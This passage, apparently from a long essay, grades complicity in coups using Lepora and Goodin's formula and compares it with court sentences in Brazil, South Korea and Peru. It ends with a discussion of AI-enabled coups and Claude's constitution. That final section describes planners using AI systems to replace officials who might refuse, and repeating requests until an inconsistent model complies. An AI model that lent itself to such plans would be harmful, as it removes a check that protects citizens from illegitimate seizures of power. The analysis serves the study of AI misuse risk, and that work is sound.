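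The lawyer's zero for shared purpose may also be too low. Lepora and Millum imagine two doctors who each give a prisoner the treatment his torturers requested. One does it only because the prisoner asks for it too, and the other because it is her job. They think it would sound fake if the second doctor said she never wanted him tortured, because she can earn her pay only by intentionally helping the torturers. On that reasoning, a salaried lawyer shares at least a little of the planners' purpose. Raising the score to 0.2 would bring the lawyer's total to 0.83, above the press officer's 0.77.

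Even without these adjustments, the original ranking could be a reasonable judgment of blame. Officials at an inquiry deciding who should work in government again have good reason to care that the press officer wanted the legislature gone.

A grade that counts whether a person shares the planners' purpose is a poor guide to which tasks to withhold. Suppose a senior official can quietly block either the drafting or the formatting of a decree. If the official blocks the formatting, the president can still read out the plain text. Blocking the drafting removes something the plan needs on routes with a combined probability of 0.8. The official should therefore block the drafting, however the lawyer drafting the decree and the press officer formatting it feel about the coup. Someone deciding whether to do a task should also disregard whether they share the planners' purpose, because a decree is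 just as useful to the planners if its author disapproves.

A review of Mellema's book says that people deciding whether to help with a wrong want to know whether helping would be justified, and an excuse that would spare them blame doesn't tell them that. The publisher's description of Lepora and Goodin's book says their formula can serve as a "decision heuristic" for assessing acts of complicity. The contribution factor can help with a decision, but the total can mislead.

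### Published criticism

In his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, Hugo Slim noted the book's "penchant for formulas" and expected some readers to find its approach too liberal or too consequentialist. Many people would rather rule out any involvement with certain regimes or industries. Slim responds that the book is mainly about noticing complicity early. Its threshold is low, so people have "a case to answer" long before they become partners in the wrong, and may examine their position while they can still change course. A press officer with a score of 0.27 has a case to answer, though it may be easy to answer.

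Lawford-Smith finds the framework hard to apply. Users must first choose among several kinds of involvement, then assess four elements, one of which has three parts and another six. She also objects that Lepora and Goodin don't explain what someone who is responsibly complicit must do. She suggests borrowing from work on people who benefit from injustice, who might have to give up the benefit or compensate the victims. A lawyer who drafted the decree might owe the prisoners more than the fee, since the lawyer did more than profit from their imprisonment.

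French (2016), in *Complicity: That Moral Monster, Troubling Matters*, is uneasy about making one person morally accountable for what another does. The formula does count the badness of someone else's wrong in the helper's score, but it multiplies that badness by the helper's own contribution and responsibility, so a minor helper in a terrible wrong does not automatically get the wrongdoer's grade.

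Henry Shue's *Complicity and torture* (2017) accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose, if this can reasonably be expected to reduce the victims' suffering. Shue doubts that this applies to a doctor who assists in the psychological torture developed by the CIA. If the torture succeeds in making a prisoner regress to a compliant state, the doctor can't treat the prisoner's stated wishes as his own. The authorities also won't let one doctor get to know the prisoner, and their control is too complete for the doctor to act independently.

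In their reply, Lepora and Goodin agree that such a prisoner might fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity. But rejecting his request for treatment on that ground would abandon him. It might also reinforce the torturers' message that he is an infant, in which case refusing would itself be complicity in the torture.

Shue's point about control applies to coups too. A ministry lawyer who agrees to draft the decree in order to include a thirty-day limit assumes that the president's staff will leave the limit in. If they can delete it later, they will still have the rest of the decree, and the limit may never take effect.

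Calain (2016), in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, praised the book as "utterly precise" and connected it with research on humanitarian workers' distress at feeling complicit. Grading contributions could help these workers, because distress is a poor measure of how much someone has contributed.

The formula also has no term for special duties, which *On Complicity and Compromise* says can increase blame. If someone drowns at a crowded beach, every competent swimmer who failed to help may be to blame, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame. Similarly, a government lawyer who swore to defend the constitution is more to blame for the decree than a freelancer who wrote the same words, so the lawyer's total should be higher than the formula gives.

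### Mistakes in the arithmetic

The totals look more precise than they are. The list's plain average is only 0.07 higher than the decree's. If there is a 0.6 chance that police files would be good enough for the arrests, the list's centrality falls to 0.2 and its average to 0.60, just below the decree's. If the coup needs the decree, the arrests and the blackout together, the list's centrality rises to 0.8 and its average to 0.80. The researcher may have no way of knowing which assumption is true. A safer conclusion is that the decree and the list both contribute a lot and the formatting contributes little.

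A helper can also easily count the same uncertainty twice. The odds based on the request's wording cover whether there is a plot at all, centrality covers which route the plotters would take, and proximity covers whether the remaining steps would happen. If the plotters have only an even chance of success and the lawyer forgets to divide by the total probability of all the routes, the decree's centrality comes out as 0.4 instead of 0.8, and its average falls from 0.63 to 0.50. This counts the chance of failure twice, because proximity already allows for the president, the cabinet or the army refusing to go along.

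A helper can also get a low score by using one description of the wrong to grade its badness and another to grade the task's centrality. Lawford-Smith points out that no single shopper causes global labour injustice, but one purchase may cause a particular worker to spend another minute sewing sleeves in unjust conditions. Suppose a researcher supplies one name that the police would never have found. If the wrong is the coup, its badness might be 1 and the name's centrality close to 0. If the wrong is that person's arrest, its badness might be only 0.05, but the name's centrality is 1. Either description is legitimate if it is used for both grades. The researcher can't multiply the badness of the arrest by the name's centrality to the coup, and an accuser can't multiply the badness of the coup by the name's centrality to the arrest.

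### Splitting the work

Suppose an aide divides a list of a hundred officials among fifty researchers, who look up two officials each. The police can manage without any two of the names, so each researcher's centrality is close to 0, but the president still gets the full list.

Grading the whole set of tasks together solves this. A set's centrality is the probability-weighted share of routes that the planners would lose if they could get none of its tasks done. The fifty pieces together score 0.5, the same as the undivided list. Grading the set also works when four researchers independently send the president's office identical lists. The office could do without any one of the researchers, but if it received none of the lists, the arrests could not go ahead as planned.

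Different tasks can also form a set. The list has a centrality of 0.5 and the blackout 0.3, and together they score 0.8 because every route except force alone needs one or the other. A set's score can be less than the sum of its members' scores. The decree and the list together also score 0.8, because every route that needs the list also needs the decree.

Someone could put the caterer's dinner in a set with the decree and give the caterer 0.8. To prevent this, we can check whether adding the dinner to any group of tasks would raise that group's score. It wouldn't, because no route needs the dinner. Each of the four identical lists passes this test, because withholding any three makes no difference but withholding all four removes half of the planners' routes, weighted by probability.

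If one helper does all fifty pieces, the helper should get the set's grade, even if the requests arrive over a month and each one looks trivial. If fifty people do the work, each person's grade depends on what they know. Researchers who share the common knowledge that Collins and de Haan describe would each be answerable for more than their own two names, but a researcher who reasonably believes that the names are for a newspaper profile lacks that knowledge. The head of the research office can withhold all fifty pieces, so they should use the set's score of 0.5 whatever the researchers know.

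### Doing without grades

One alternative to combining grades is to refuse any part in a grave wrong. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) supports this rule by arguing that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are blameworthy whether or not they causally contribute to it. A lawyer who follows the rule doesn't have to guess whether the cabinet will object, so can't use an optimistic guess as an excuse. The rule also works against a president who recruits only replaceable people, because if they all follow it, the replacements will refuse too.

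Lepora and Millum think doctors should sometimes be complicit in torture, but they still want medical codes to forbid it outright. A clear ban expresses condemnation of torture and hope for a world in which doctors never have a reason to be involved. It also gives a doctor under pressure a binding rule to cite. They would allow for hard cases when deciding whether to punish someone for breaking the ban. In a coup, a junior press officer may find it easier and safer to say "I'm not allowed to do that" than to argue with the president's aide about the constitution. AI developers have also adopted absolute prohibitions for some requests.

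The rule applies only once the helper knows, or should know, that the work is part of a grave wrong, and that is often the hardest thing to establish. It would also bar a surgeon from amputating a prisoner's limb under anaesthetic to prevent an untrained official from doing it instead.

Theories that base blame on participation can also assign it to too many people. Lawford-Smith describes Manu, who clears picnickers from a park so that his workmates can play rugby. In one version, he shouts, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. She argues that Christopher Kutz's principle would make the workmates accountable for this because Manu did it for the sake of their game, which seems implausible if they knew nothing about it.

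An alternative is to ignore complicity and compare the expected harm of helping with the expected harm of refusing, since that is the choice the helper faces. Suppose a coup would be 10,000 times as bad as turning away one honest requester, and withholding the list would cut the coup's chance of success by 25 percentage points. For a routine request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serving a plot, refusing prevents an expected harm of 0.0001 × 0.25 × 10,000, or 0.25. Refusing also causes an expected harm of about 1, because the requester is almost certainly honest, so the researcher should help.

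If the request also asks for home addresses, the earlier calculation gives a 4.8% chance of a plot. Refusing prevents an expected harm of 120 and causes a loss of about 0.95, so it is much better than helping, though asking questions first may be better still.

This method can also handle some kinds of split work. If a shop reorders shirts after every hundred sales, one purchase usually changes nothing, but Lawford-Smith notes that it has some chance of triggering the next order. Similarly, each of the fifty researchers may have a small chance of supplying the name that makes the arrests worth attempting.

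This calculation works much less well when helpers are easy to replace. If a refused plotter has a 99.9% chance of getting the same list of addresses from someone else, refusing prevents an expected harm of only 0.12. That is less than the 0.95 lost by refusing, so the calculation favours handing over the list. If every researcher reasons this way, the plotter gets it from the first person asked. The researcher could include the risk of setting a bad example, but the grade for the work already shows how much the plotter would gain from it.

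All three approaches are worth using. Refusal is the best starting point once a seizure is highly probable, while weighing expected harm helps most when a plot is only possible. Grading the work shows which help is most important to withhold, even when someone else might supply it.

### Choosing a response

The response depends on how likely the work is to serve a seizure of power and how much it would contribute if it did. The table uses broad categories because the scores aren't precise enough for finer ones.

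| What the helper has reason to believe | The work would contribute little | The work would contribute a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing suggests a seizure | Help | Help, but leave out anything the stated purpose doesn't need |
| Some details don't fit the stated purpose | Help with changes | Ask before starting |
| A seizure is highly probable | Decline | Decline |

A press officer can format a routine release about road repairs. A lawyer can draft a decree for a real flood, but should leave out any clause that postpones the legislature's sittings.

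Changes are worthwhile only if they reduce what a plotter could gain. Lepora and Millum describe a doctor whom torturers ask to certify a prisoner's fitness. She knows that they will use the certificate to plan the torture, and that the prisoner has a heart problem and could die if they don't know about it. When she asks him what he wants, he says he wants to stay alive, so she reports the risks to his life but leaves out anything else that might help the torturers, such as his fear of death. A researcher can similarly supply officials' office contacts but leave out their home addresses.

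The researcher shouldn't ask as a formality and then do the work whatever the answer. If the aide can't explain why the list needs home addresses, the researcher should leave them out, and should decline altogether if a seizure now seems highly probable. The same applies if the aide says there is no time to explain, because a deadline isn't a reason to include the addresses.

Even slight help is usually worth declining when a seizure is highly probable, because the helper often loses little by refusing. Any danger the helper would face for refusing also matters. Lepora and Millum think that a promotion does not justify complicity and that doctors should accept moderate risks, but that a credible threat to a doctor's life can excuse helping. They mention an Iraqi doctor who was executed for refusing to take part in torture. They say he may have acted nobly, but that many people would consider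 his refusal more than duty required.

A greater good can also justify an exception. Lepora and Goodin think aid organisations were right to provide medical help in the Rwandan camps at the height of the cholera epidemic, even though working there helped the militias. A lawyer who wants to soften the decree would need similarly strong reasons to expect that the softer text would survive and protect people.

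A helper who can't safely refuse can still keep evidence. Lepora and Millum note that doctors forced to assist with torture have often been among the first sources of essential information for international tribunals. A lawyer in that position could save each draft of the decree and record who asked for which clause.

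## How courts have ranked the helpers in coups and attempted coups

The grades so far describe an imaginary coup. Judges who try real plotters must reach a separate verdict on each person who worked on the same plan, whether president, minister, officer or adviser. Since 2025, courts in Brazil, South Korea and Peru have done this for people who drafted a decree, planned arrests or helped prepare an announcement. Their rankings are a useful check on the grades, although the law limits the distinctions a judge can draw.

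### The law's tiers

International courts separate helpers mainly by how much the crime depended on them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using child soldiers. The judges held that to count as a co-perpetrator, someone who commits a crime jointly with others, a person must make an "essential" contribution to the common plan. They reasoned that co-perpetrators share control of the crime because each could frustrate it by not doing their part. Judge Adrian Fulford objected that this test makes a court guess what would have happened without the accused, a difficulty that also arises with India's Emergency.

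The threshold is lower for people who only aid and abet. In 1998 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the help had a "substantial effect" on the crime, which it can have without being necessary. Judges looked for a "significant" contribution in the Rwandan spokesman's press releases, and lawyers usually read that as a lower threshold still.

A court tries the coup that took place, so if that coup relied on a decree, the judges may well call the decree essential. They may do so even if the decree has a centrality of 0.8, which would fall just short of essential if they considered every route. The lawyer who wrote the decree is harder to rank, because a lawyer whom the president could have replaced within the hour had little control over the crime and might count only as an aider and abettor.

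Some national penal codes set punishment by similar tiers. Article 45 of Argentina's code gives the full penalty to anyone whose help was such that, without it, the crime "no habría podido cometerse" (could not have happened). The court that convicted Ford's managers used this tier. Article 25 of Peru's code has nearly the same test. Article 29 of Brazil's code instead applies the penalty for the crime to everyone who contributes in any way, according to their culpability, but lets a judge reduce it for participation "de menor importância" (of minor importance).

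Article 87 of South Korea's Criminal Act applies only to insurrection, and ranks people mostly by their place in the group.

| Code | Upper tier | Lower tier | Effect of the lower tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | Necessary help | Any other help | Penalty falls by a third to a half |
| Peru | Necessary help | Any other intentional help | Judge reduces the penalty by a prudent amount |
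| Brazil | Any contribution | Participation of minor importance | Penalty can fall by a sixth to a third |
| South Korea | Ringleaders (death or life); plotters, commanders and others with essential duties (at least five years, up to death) | People who merely follow or join in | At most five years |

Suppose the full sentence for helping with a coup is 12 years. A secondary accomplice in Argentina would get about six to eight years, and a minor participant in Brazil about eight to ten. Under either code, a press officer convicted of formatting the release could receive at least half of the lawyer's sentence. In the earlier averages, the press officer's score was less than half of the lawyer's.

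Under the Argentine and Peruvian codes, a small difference in how much two people helped can also decide who gets a reduced sentence. Suppose two researchers supplied almost equally useful lists. If the judges think the police could just about have managed without one list but not the other, only the researcher who supplied the dispensable list gets the reduction.

### Brazil's unsigned decree

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. Prosecutors accused him and his circle of plotting to stay in power, partly through a decree he never signed. A Supreme Court panel tried the defendants in groups between September and December 2025. The sentences below come from reports in Correio Braziliense (2025), a Brasília newspaper.

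| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jair Bolsonaro | Led the plot | 27 years 3 months |
| Mario Fernandes, retired general | Accused of writing a plan to kill the president-elect and others | 26 years 6 months |
| Walter Braga Netto, general and running mate | Member of the leading group | 26 years |
| Silvinei Vasques, head of the highway police | Accused of using roadblocks to keep opposition voters from the polls | 24 years 6 months |
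| Filipe Martins, presidential adviser | Accused of drafting the decree | 21 years |
| Marcelo Câmara, presidential adviser | Accused of tracking a Supreme Court judge | 21 years |
| Seven members of the disinformation group | Accused of spreading false claims about the election | Up to 17 years |

Investigators described Martins as the plot's intellectual mentor as well as the author of its decree. According to Correio Braziliense, they said the draft provided for the arrest of Supreme Court judges, including Alexandre de Moraes and Gilmar Mendes, so it also served partly as an arrest list. Bolsonaro acknowledged in court that he had met Martins and a lawyer, who brought a draft decree and a study of article 142, the constitution's article on the armed forces. If the investigators were right, Martins resembles the lawyer who helps decide what the decree should do, rather than the one who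 drafts it as instructed.

The defendants argued that an unsigned draft is mere preparation. Brazil's penal code makes this harder to argue than for most crimes, because it defines the two main offences as *trying* to depose the government, or *trying* to abolish the democratic order, by violence or serious threat. A failed coup is therefore a complete offence, but the court must still decide whether the defendants had begun trying.

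The majority held that it had. They followed Moraes in treating the draft as one act in a longer course of conduct that included presenting it to the heads of the armed forces. Justice Luiz Fux dissented in Bolsonaro's case, partly because he regarded much of this as preparation that the law does not punish. The majority's approach is closer to the American "substantial step" test than to the "dangerous proximity" test. It did not depend on how likely the generals were to agree, and the army and air force commanders had refused.

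Moraes led the case as its rapporteur but was also one of the people the plotters wanted to arrest, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. However, Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025) reports that the panel convicted five of the six defendants in Martins's group by four votes to none on 16 December and acquitted the sixth.

The fifth person convicted was Marília de Alencar, a former intelligence director at the justice ministry. Prosecutors said she had commissioned data on where the opposition's voters lived to help the highway police place roadblocks. The other four were each convicted of five crimes, including damage to protected buildings, but Correio Braziliense's *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe* (2025) lists fewer for Alencar. Data about thousands of voters can't show where any one person lives, so her help differed in kind from Câmara's. It could still have been central to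 the roadblocks, since the police had to know which roads to choose.

The disinformation group's work was closer to the press officer's, but its members were accused of spreading falsehoods to undermine an election, which is far more than adding a letterhead to someone else's text. On the earlier scale, they belong with the people who write and broadcast announcements. The court convicted all seven, most of them military men, on 21 October, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF condena “núcleo da desinformação”* (2025).

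According to Correio da Manhã's *STF condena "kids pretos" por tentativa de golpe* (2025), the judges convicted nine people from the operational group, made up mainly of soldiers, on 18 November and acquitted a general. They reduced the charges against two of the nine, convicting them only of criminal association and of stirring up hostility involving the armed forces. A lesser offence can reduce a sentence much more than the discount of a sixth to a third for minor participation, so a ranking based on the discount alone would understate how differently the judges treated these defendants.

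### South Korea's martial law

Yoon Suk-yeol, South Korea's president, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*, lists the sentences of the defence minister and police chiefs tried with him. 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"*, reports that the same court sentenced five military commanders in September.

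| Defendant | Role | First sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoon Suk-yeol, president | Led the insurrection | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Planned it with Yoon | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | Wrote a memo that included 14 arrests | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence commander | Sent troops and passed on an order to drag out legislators | 15 years |
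| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Took part in the blockade | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | Issued the martial law proclamation | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces commander | Sent troops into the Assembly | 9 years |
| Mok Hyun-tae, head of the Assembly's guards | Took part in the blockade | 3 years |

The five commanders were all guilty of carrying out essential duties, which is the middle tier of article 87. Penalties in that tier range from five years in prison to death, so the judges had to do most of the ranking themselves.

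After Yoon made him martial law commander, Park An-su issued the proclamation, which banned all political activity, and asked the police chief to close the Assembly. The court found that the police began a second blockade after seeing the proclamation, and that this blockade kept out everyone, including legislators. This is good evidence for the earlier claim that a decree gives officers a reason to obey, and for a high centrality score.

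Even so, Park's sentence was one of the lighter ones. 최 reports that the judges found too little evidence that he had joined in the planning, and gave him credit for forbidding the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. Park also didn't write the text, since Kim Yong-hyun has said that he drafted it himself. Kim's 30-year sentence can't be treated as the penalty for drafting alone, because he also directed the troops as minister.

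Yeo In-hyung's memo covered the arrest of 14 prominent people, the running of detention facilities and the seizure of the election commission's servers. The judges found that he had met Yoon and Kim several times before the declaration to discuss how to carry it out, and that events largely followed the memo. He was therefore sentenced to 18 years for much more than compiling a list. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, he was a plan-maker, but the court could not show that Park was one.

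Lower-ranking officers received sentences for carrying out the arrests and the blockade. 서울신문's *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026), a newspaper report, says that on 27 August the court sentenced former officers to between 5 and 12 years and acquitted others. Kim Hyun-tae, who had commanded the unit blockading the Assembly, received the longest term.

The cases of two ministers show that a criminal task can look ordinary. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, gave the fire agency Yoon's instructions about cutting off power and water to media outlets. The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, told officials who handle travel bans to stand by and had staff check how much room the prisons had, which a justice ministry might do in any ordinary week. *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단…"국회 권능 정지 시도"* (최, 2026) reports that each man now has a nine-year sentence from an appeal court, and that the court that first tried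 Park found he knew martial law was unconstitutional when he gave the instructions.

Prosecutors instead treated the statement to foreign media as an abuse of authority, accusing Yoon of having officials give reporters a false account of martial law. A public official commits that offence by making someone do work they have no duty to do, or by obstructing their rights. The charge therefore treats the press official as someone the president wronged, and a court can rule on it without deciding how much the statement helped the insurrection. The bulldozer vandal in Bazargan-Forward's example wrongs the careless employee in a similar way.

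### Judging Han Duck-soo act by act

The most useful judgment for grading single tasks concerns Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister. An appeal court had convicted him of taking part in the insurrection on the basis of three acts. On 19 November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court overturned his 15-year sentence because it disagreed with the appeal court about one of those acts.

Before the declaration, Han suggested that Yoon hold a cabinet meeting and helped gather enough ministers for a quorum. Afterwards, he pressed the ministers to sign a document about the meeting, and discussed with Lee Sang-min how to blockade institutions and cut off media outlets. 최 (2026), in *대법, '한덕수 사건' 파기환송…"계엄 전 내란 가담 증명 부족"[종합]*, explains that nine judges found insufficient proof that Han was guilty over the cabinet meeting but accepted the convictions for the two later acts. The appeal court had given a single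 sentence for all the convictions, so it must now set a new one.

Insurrection in South Korea requires both an intention to do the act and a purpose of subverting the constitution. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must strictly prove that the defendant had this purpose at the time of each act. The defendant must at least recognise that the constitution might be subverted, be willing to accept that result, and act towards it. This standard is harder to meet than Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions, which a helper can meet while hating the plan, but easier to meet than Judge Learned Hand's test, under which an accomplice must wish to bring the crime about.

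The majority found too little evidence that Han knew, before the declaration, how many troops Yoon would send or that Yoon planned to blockade key institutions. Han had warned Yoon about the economic damage and urged other ministers to talk him out of declaring martial law. The cabinet meeting was a sham, but the judges blamed that on Yoon's haste. They also worried that if suggesting a cabinet meeting could count as joining an insurrection, future officials would find it safer not to suggest one.

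Three judges dissented, pointing out that Yoon had already given Han the proclamation, and that Han gathered the quorum and sought the signatures in the same place within an hour or two. They also argued that in a self-coup, the attack on the constitution looks like normal official business, so following legal procedure doesn't show whether an official was doing lawful work or taking part. A prime minister also has a duty to check the president, so Han was more like the lifeguard than one of the other swimmers.

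Both sides have a point, because a cabinet meeting could hinder Yoon or help him. A real meeting would have added a choice node, since the ministers might have stopped him, and so reduced the proximity of everyone else's work. A sham meeting removes an obstacle by making the declaration look lawful. Which kind of meeting Han could expect depended on how open Yoon was to persuasion. The dissenters thought Yoon's mind was made up, in which case the meeting could only help him.

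On Lepora and Goodin's account, the proclamation counts heavily against Han, because someone who has read a ban on all political activity can see what the plan is for without knowing the number of soldiers. He would probably meet that account's conditions for complicity even before the declaration, though his attempts to dissuade Yoon would keep his score for shared purpose low. The majority's doubt about his purpose doesn't contradict this, because a court can acquit someone of insurrection without finding them blameless.

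The court also upheld Han's conviction for signing a proclamation document after martial law had ended, to cover up legal flaws, and then having it destroyed. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) describes this as falsifying official documents. The attempt to seize power was already over, so a separate offence fits the act better than a share of the guilt for the insurrection.

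Most of the South Korean results could still change. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 on Yoon's appeal against his life sentence, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to the reporter 홍 (2026), in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나[계엄 2년⑤]*. Lee Sang-min and Park Sung-jae are waiting for the Supreme Court to rule. But Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing investigators has been final since July, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

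### Pedro Castillo's speech

On 7 December 2022 Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced in a televised speech that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The attempt collapsed within hours. On 27 November 2025 the Supreme Court's special criminal chamber sentenced him to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison.

International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, reports that the court acquitted Castillo of rebellion but convicted him of conspiracy to commit it. Peru's code defines rebellion as rising up in arms, and a speech alone does not easily fit that definition. The code punishes conspirators for agreeing to rebel, even if no rebellion follows.

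Prosecutors accused two of Castillo's allies, Prime Minister Betssy Chávez and chief adviser Aníbal Torres, of helping to prepare the speech. Castillo said his ministers had not known what was in it, according to KEYT, an American television station. The court convicted both, along with the interior minister, Willy Huerta, whose prison term it suspended.

Chávez received the same sentence as the president, according to *Peru* (2025), from the state news agency Andina. Torres received 6 years and 8 months, which Peru Reports' *Peru’s Supreme Court sentences former President Pedro Castillo to over 11 years* (2025) attributes to his advanced age. The equal sentences are less surprising for conspiracy than they would be for rebellion. Conspiracy consists of joining the agreement, so a judge has less reason to compare how much each person would have contributed.

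The speech is also hard to match with one of the three running examples. It was an announcement, but Castillo also claimed to dissolve Congress by giving it, so anyone who chose its words did much the same work as the drafter of a decree. Someone who only set the finished text in large type for him to read would have been doing the press officer's job.

### What else moves a sentence

A prison term depends on more than the help someone gave, and rank is one of the other factors. Correio Braziliense's *Braga Netto pega a 2ª maior pena* (2025) lists, among the reasons for the general's 26-year sentence, his top rank and his great influence over the army and the plot's leader. Rank overlaps with contribution, since a general's support can bring in other officers. But rank can also increase blame by itself, because it carries special duties, and the sentence doesn't show how much was for each.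 The South Korean police sentences also fall with rank. For the same blockade, the national chief received 12 years, the head of the Seoul police 10 and the head of the Assembly's guards 3.

Cooperating with investigators can reverse the order of sentences. The South Korean judges thought Kwak Jong-keun had played the leading role in sending special forces to stop the Assembly's vote, yet his nine-year sentence was the shortest of the five commanders'. The law required a reduction because he had made a written statement early in the investigation and testified consistently. In Brazil, Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid made a plea bargain and received two years in an open regime. Both sentences understate how much the men did.

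Yeo's prison time also reflects other charges. His 18 years include punishment for lying under oath, and on 4 December 2026 an appeal court gave him 10 more years in a separate case over drones sent to Pyongyang. Prosecutors called the drone flights an attempt to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun each received 23 years in that case, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

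The length of a sentence also depends on how the court combines penalties. A Brazilian government filing quotes a sentencing reform for coup crimes committed in the same context. Under the reform, a judge would take the most serious penalty and increase it by between a sixth and a half, instead of adding the penalties together. If a drafter's two main offences carried eight years and six years, adding them would give 14 years, while the reform would give at most 12 for the same contribution.

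Judges also take results into account, which Lepora and Goodin would not. The court that sentenced Yoon gave the near absence of violence as one reason for choosing life imprisonment instead of death. Lee Jin-woo got some credit because his troops used no direct force, although the judges said this was partly because the soldiers stalled and citizens resisted. He had at least told his troops to go unarmed, which he could control, but the citizens' resistance is not evidence of how he acted.

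Sentences also depend on what is proved, and courts can disagree about that. Park Sung-jae's term fell from 25 years to 9 after the appeal court overturned some of the findings against him, including one about sending prosecutors to help. Han's fell from 23 years to 15, partly because the appeal court did not find him guilty of failing to restrain Yoon. Lee Sang-min's rose on appeal from 7 years to 9, the same as Park's.

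### The courts' order and the grades

The courts give little reason to rank drafting the decree above compiling the list, or the reverse. In Brazil, the man accused of drafting the decree and the man accused of tracking a judge each received 21 years. This is the cleanest comparison available, because the same panel sentenced them on the same day for the same five crimes. In South Korea, the author of the arrest memo received 8 years more than the officer who issued the proclamation, but the defence minister, who says he drafted the proclamation, received 12 years more than the author of the memo. The earlier averages for the two tasks were also too close to rank one above the other.

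Planning explains the difference between Yeo and Park An-su better than the names of their tasks do. The judges stressed Yeo's preparation and could not prove that Park took part in the preparation. Planning also mattered in the earlier example with six factors, where helping to design the plan and close its gaps roughly doubled a lawyer's contribution. This suggests that the contribution factor should give considerable weight to a person's role in planning, and that a table with only centrality, proximity and irreversibility leaves out something judges consistently look for.

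Proximity seems to matter less to the courts than it does to Lepora and Goodin. Martins wrote for a president who never signed, and two of the three service chiefs refused to join, yet he received a longer sentence than Yeo, whose troops set out. Penalties differ between countries, so the sentence lengths alone prove little. But the Brazilian court's reasoning did not depend on how many people could still have refused. One explanation is that the offence consists of trying, so the number of choices left matters mainly in deciding whether an attempt has begun.

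The cases do not directly test the lowest grade. None of the convictions described here was for formatting or typing a document, or for bringing dinner to people working late. We would expect this if such tasks have a centrality of 0, but it may also be because prosecutors have limited time and want to reach the people at the top, and because it is hard to prove what a junior employee knew about a text somebody else wrote.

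## How AI developers' rules and tests treat single tasks

In Brazil and South Korea, some of the people the president needed refused to cooperate. A president who could give more of the work to AI systems would need fewer people, and the plan would depend partly on how those systems respond to requests for decrees, lists and press releases.

### Many hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this important check by replacing enough of them. One of the paper's main worries is that a head of state could fill government offices and the armed forces with AI systems that obey only that leader. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes the same "many hands" argument. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic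 uses it in training. The company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and hopes that Claude's refusals can provide some of the check that human refusals have provided.

Suppose a coup needs ten officials whom nobody can replace, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one AI model does all ten jobs, also has a 90% chance of going along, and responds the same way every time, the chance is 90%. Using the model would improve the planners' odds even though it is no more likely to go along than each official, because the plan would depend on one decision instead of ten.

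Real officials don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do. Planners can also often replace someone who refuses. Models aren't perfectly consistent either, but inconsistency can also help planners, because they can easily repeat a request. If a model complied with one in ten identical requests at random, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, a ministry lawyer who had refused nine times would probably have warned a colleague.

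Replacing people also changes the grade of the work that remains. The decree's proximity was about 0.6, which included a 0.85 chance that officers would enforce it. If AI systems that always obey enforced it instead, that chance would become 1 and the decree's proximity would rise to 0.72. The grade would change even though the lawyer wrote the same text, because fewer people could still stop the decree.

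A model may have more information about the plan than the human staff did, or less. If an aide uses one long conversation for the decree, the list and the release, that conversation contains most of the plan, whereas the lawyer, the researcher and the press officer might never have met. If the aide starts a new conversation for each task, the model may have no more information than the researchers who each looked up two names.

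A model can act only on what it sees in a conversation, but its developer can change how it responds in every conversation. The developer can thus withhold all the work the planners would get from the model, much as the head of a research office can withhold all fifty pieces of a list, so it should grade the tasks as a set when writing the rules. This doesn't require deciding whether a model can deserve blame, because the rules depend only on what the model's work contributes to the plan.

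### Claude's constitution

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgment may be too unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A coup meets all three conditions, so the constitution absolutely prohibits helping with flagrant seizures of power and leaves less obvious cases to Claude's judgment.

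The ban covers the press release as well as the decree if the request makes the seizure obvious. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that even slight help is usually worth declining once a seizure is highly probable. But most of a plotter's requests would not be flagrant. For these, the constitution lists considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm, several of which resemble Lepora and Goodin's factors.

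| Consideration in the constitution | Closest factor in Lepora and Goodin | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual impact | Centrality | Could also fall because someone else would do the task |
| Whether Claude is the proximate cause | Proximity | Separates causing harm from helping someone who causes it, without counting the choices that remain |
| Severity, including reversibility | Badness and irreversibility | Concerns the final harm, not what a single task locks in |
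| How many people the harm affects | Badness | Little |
| How far Claude is responsible | Responsibility | Little; the example is someone deceiving Claude |

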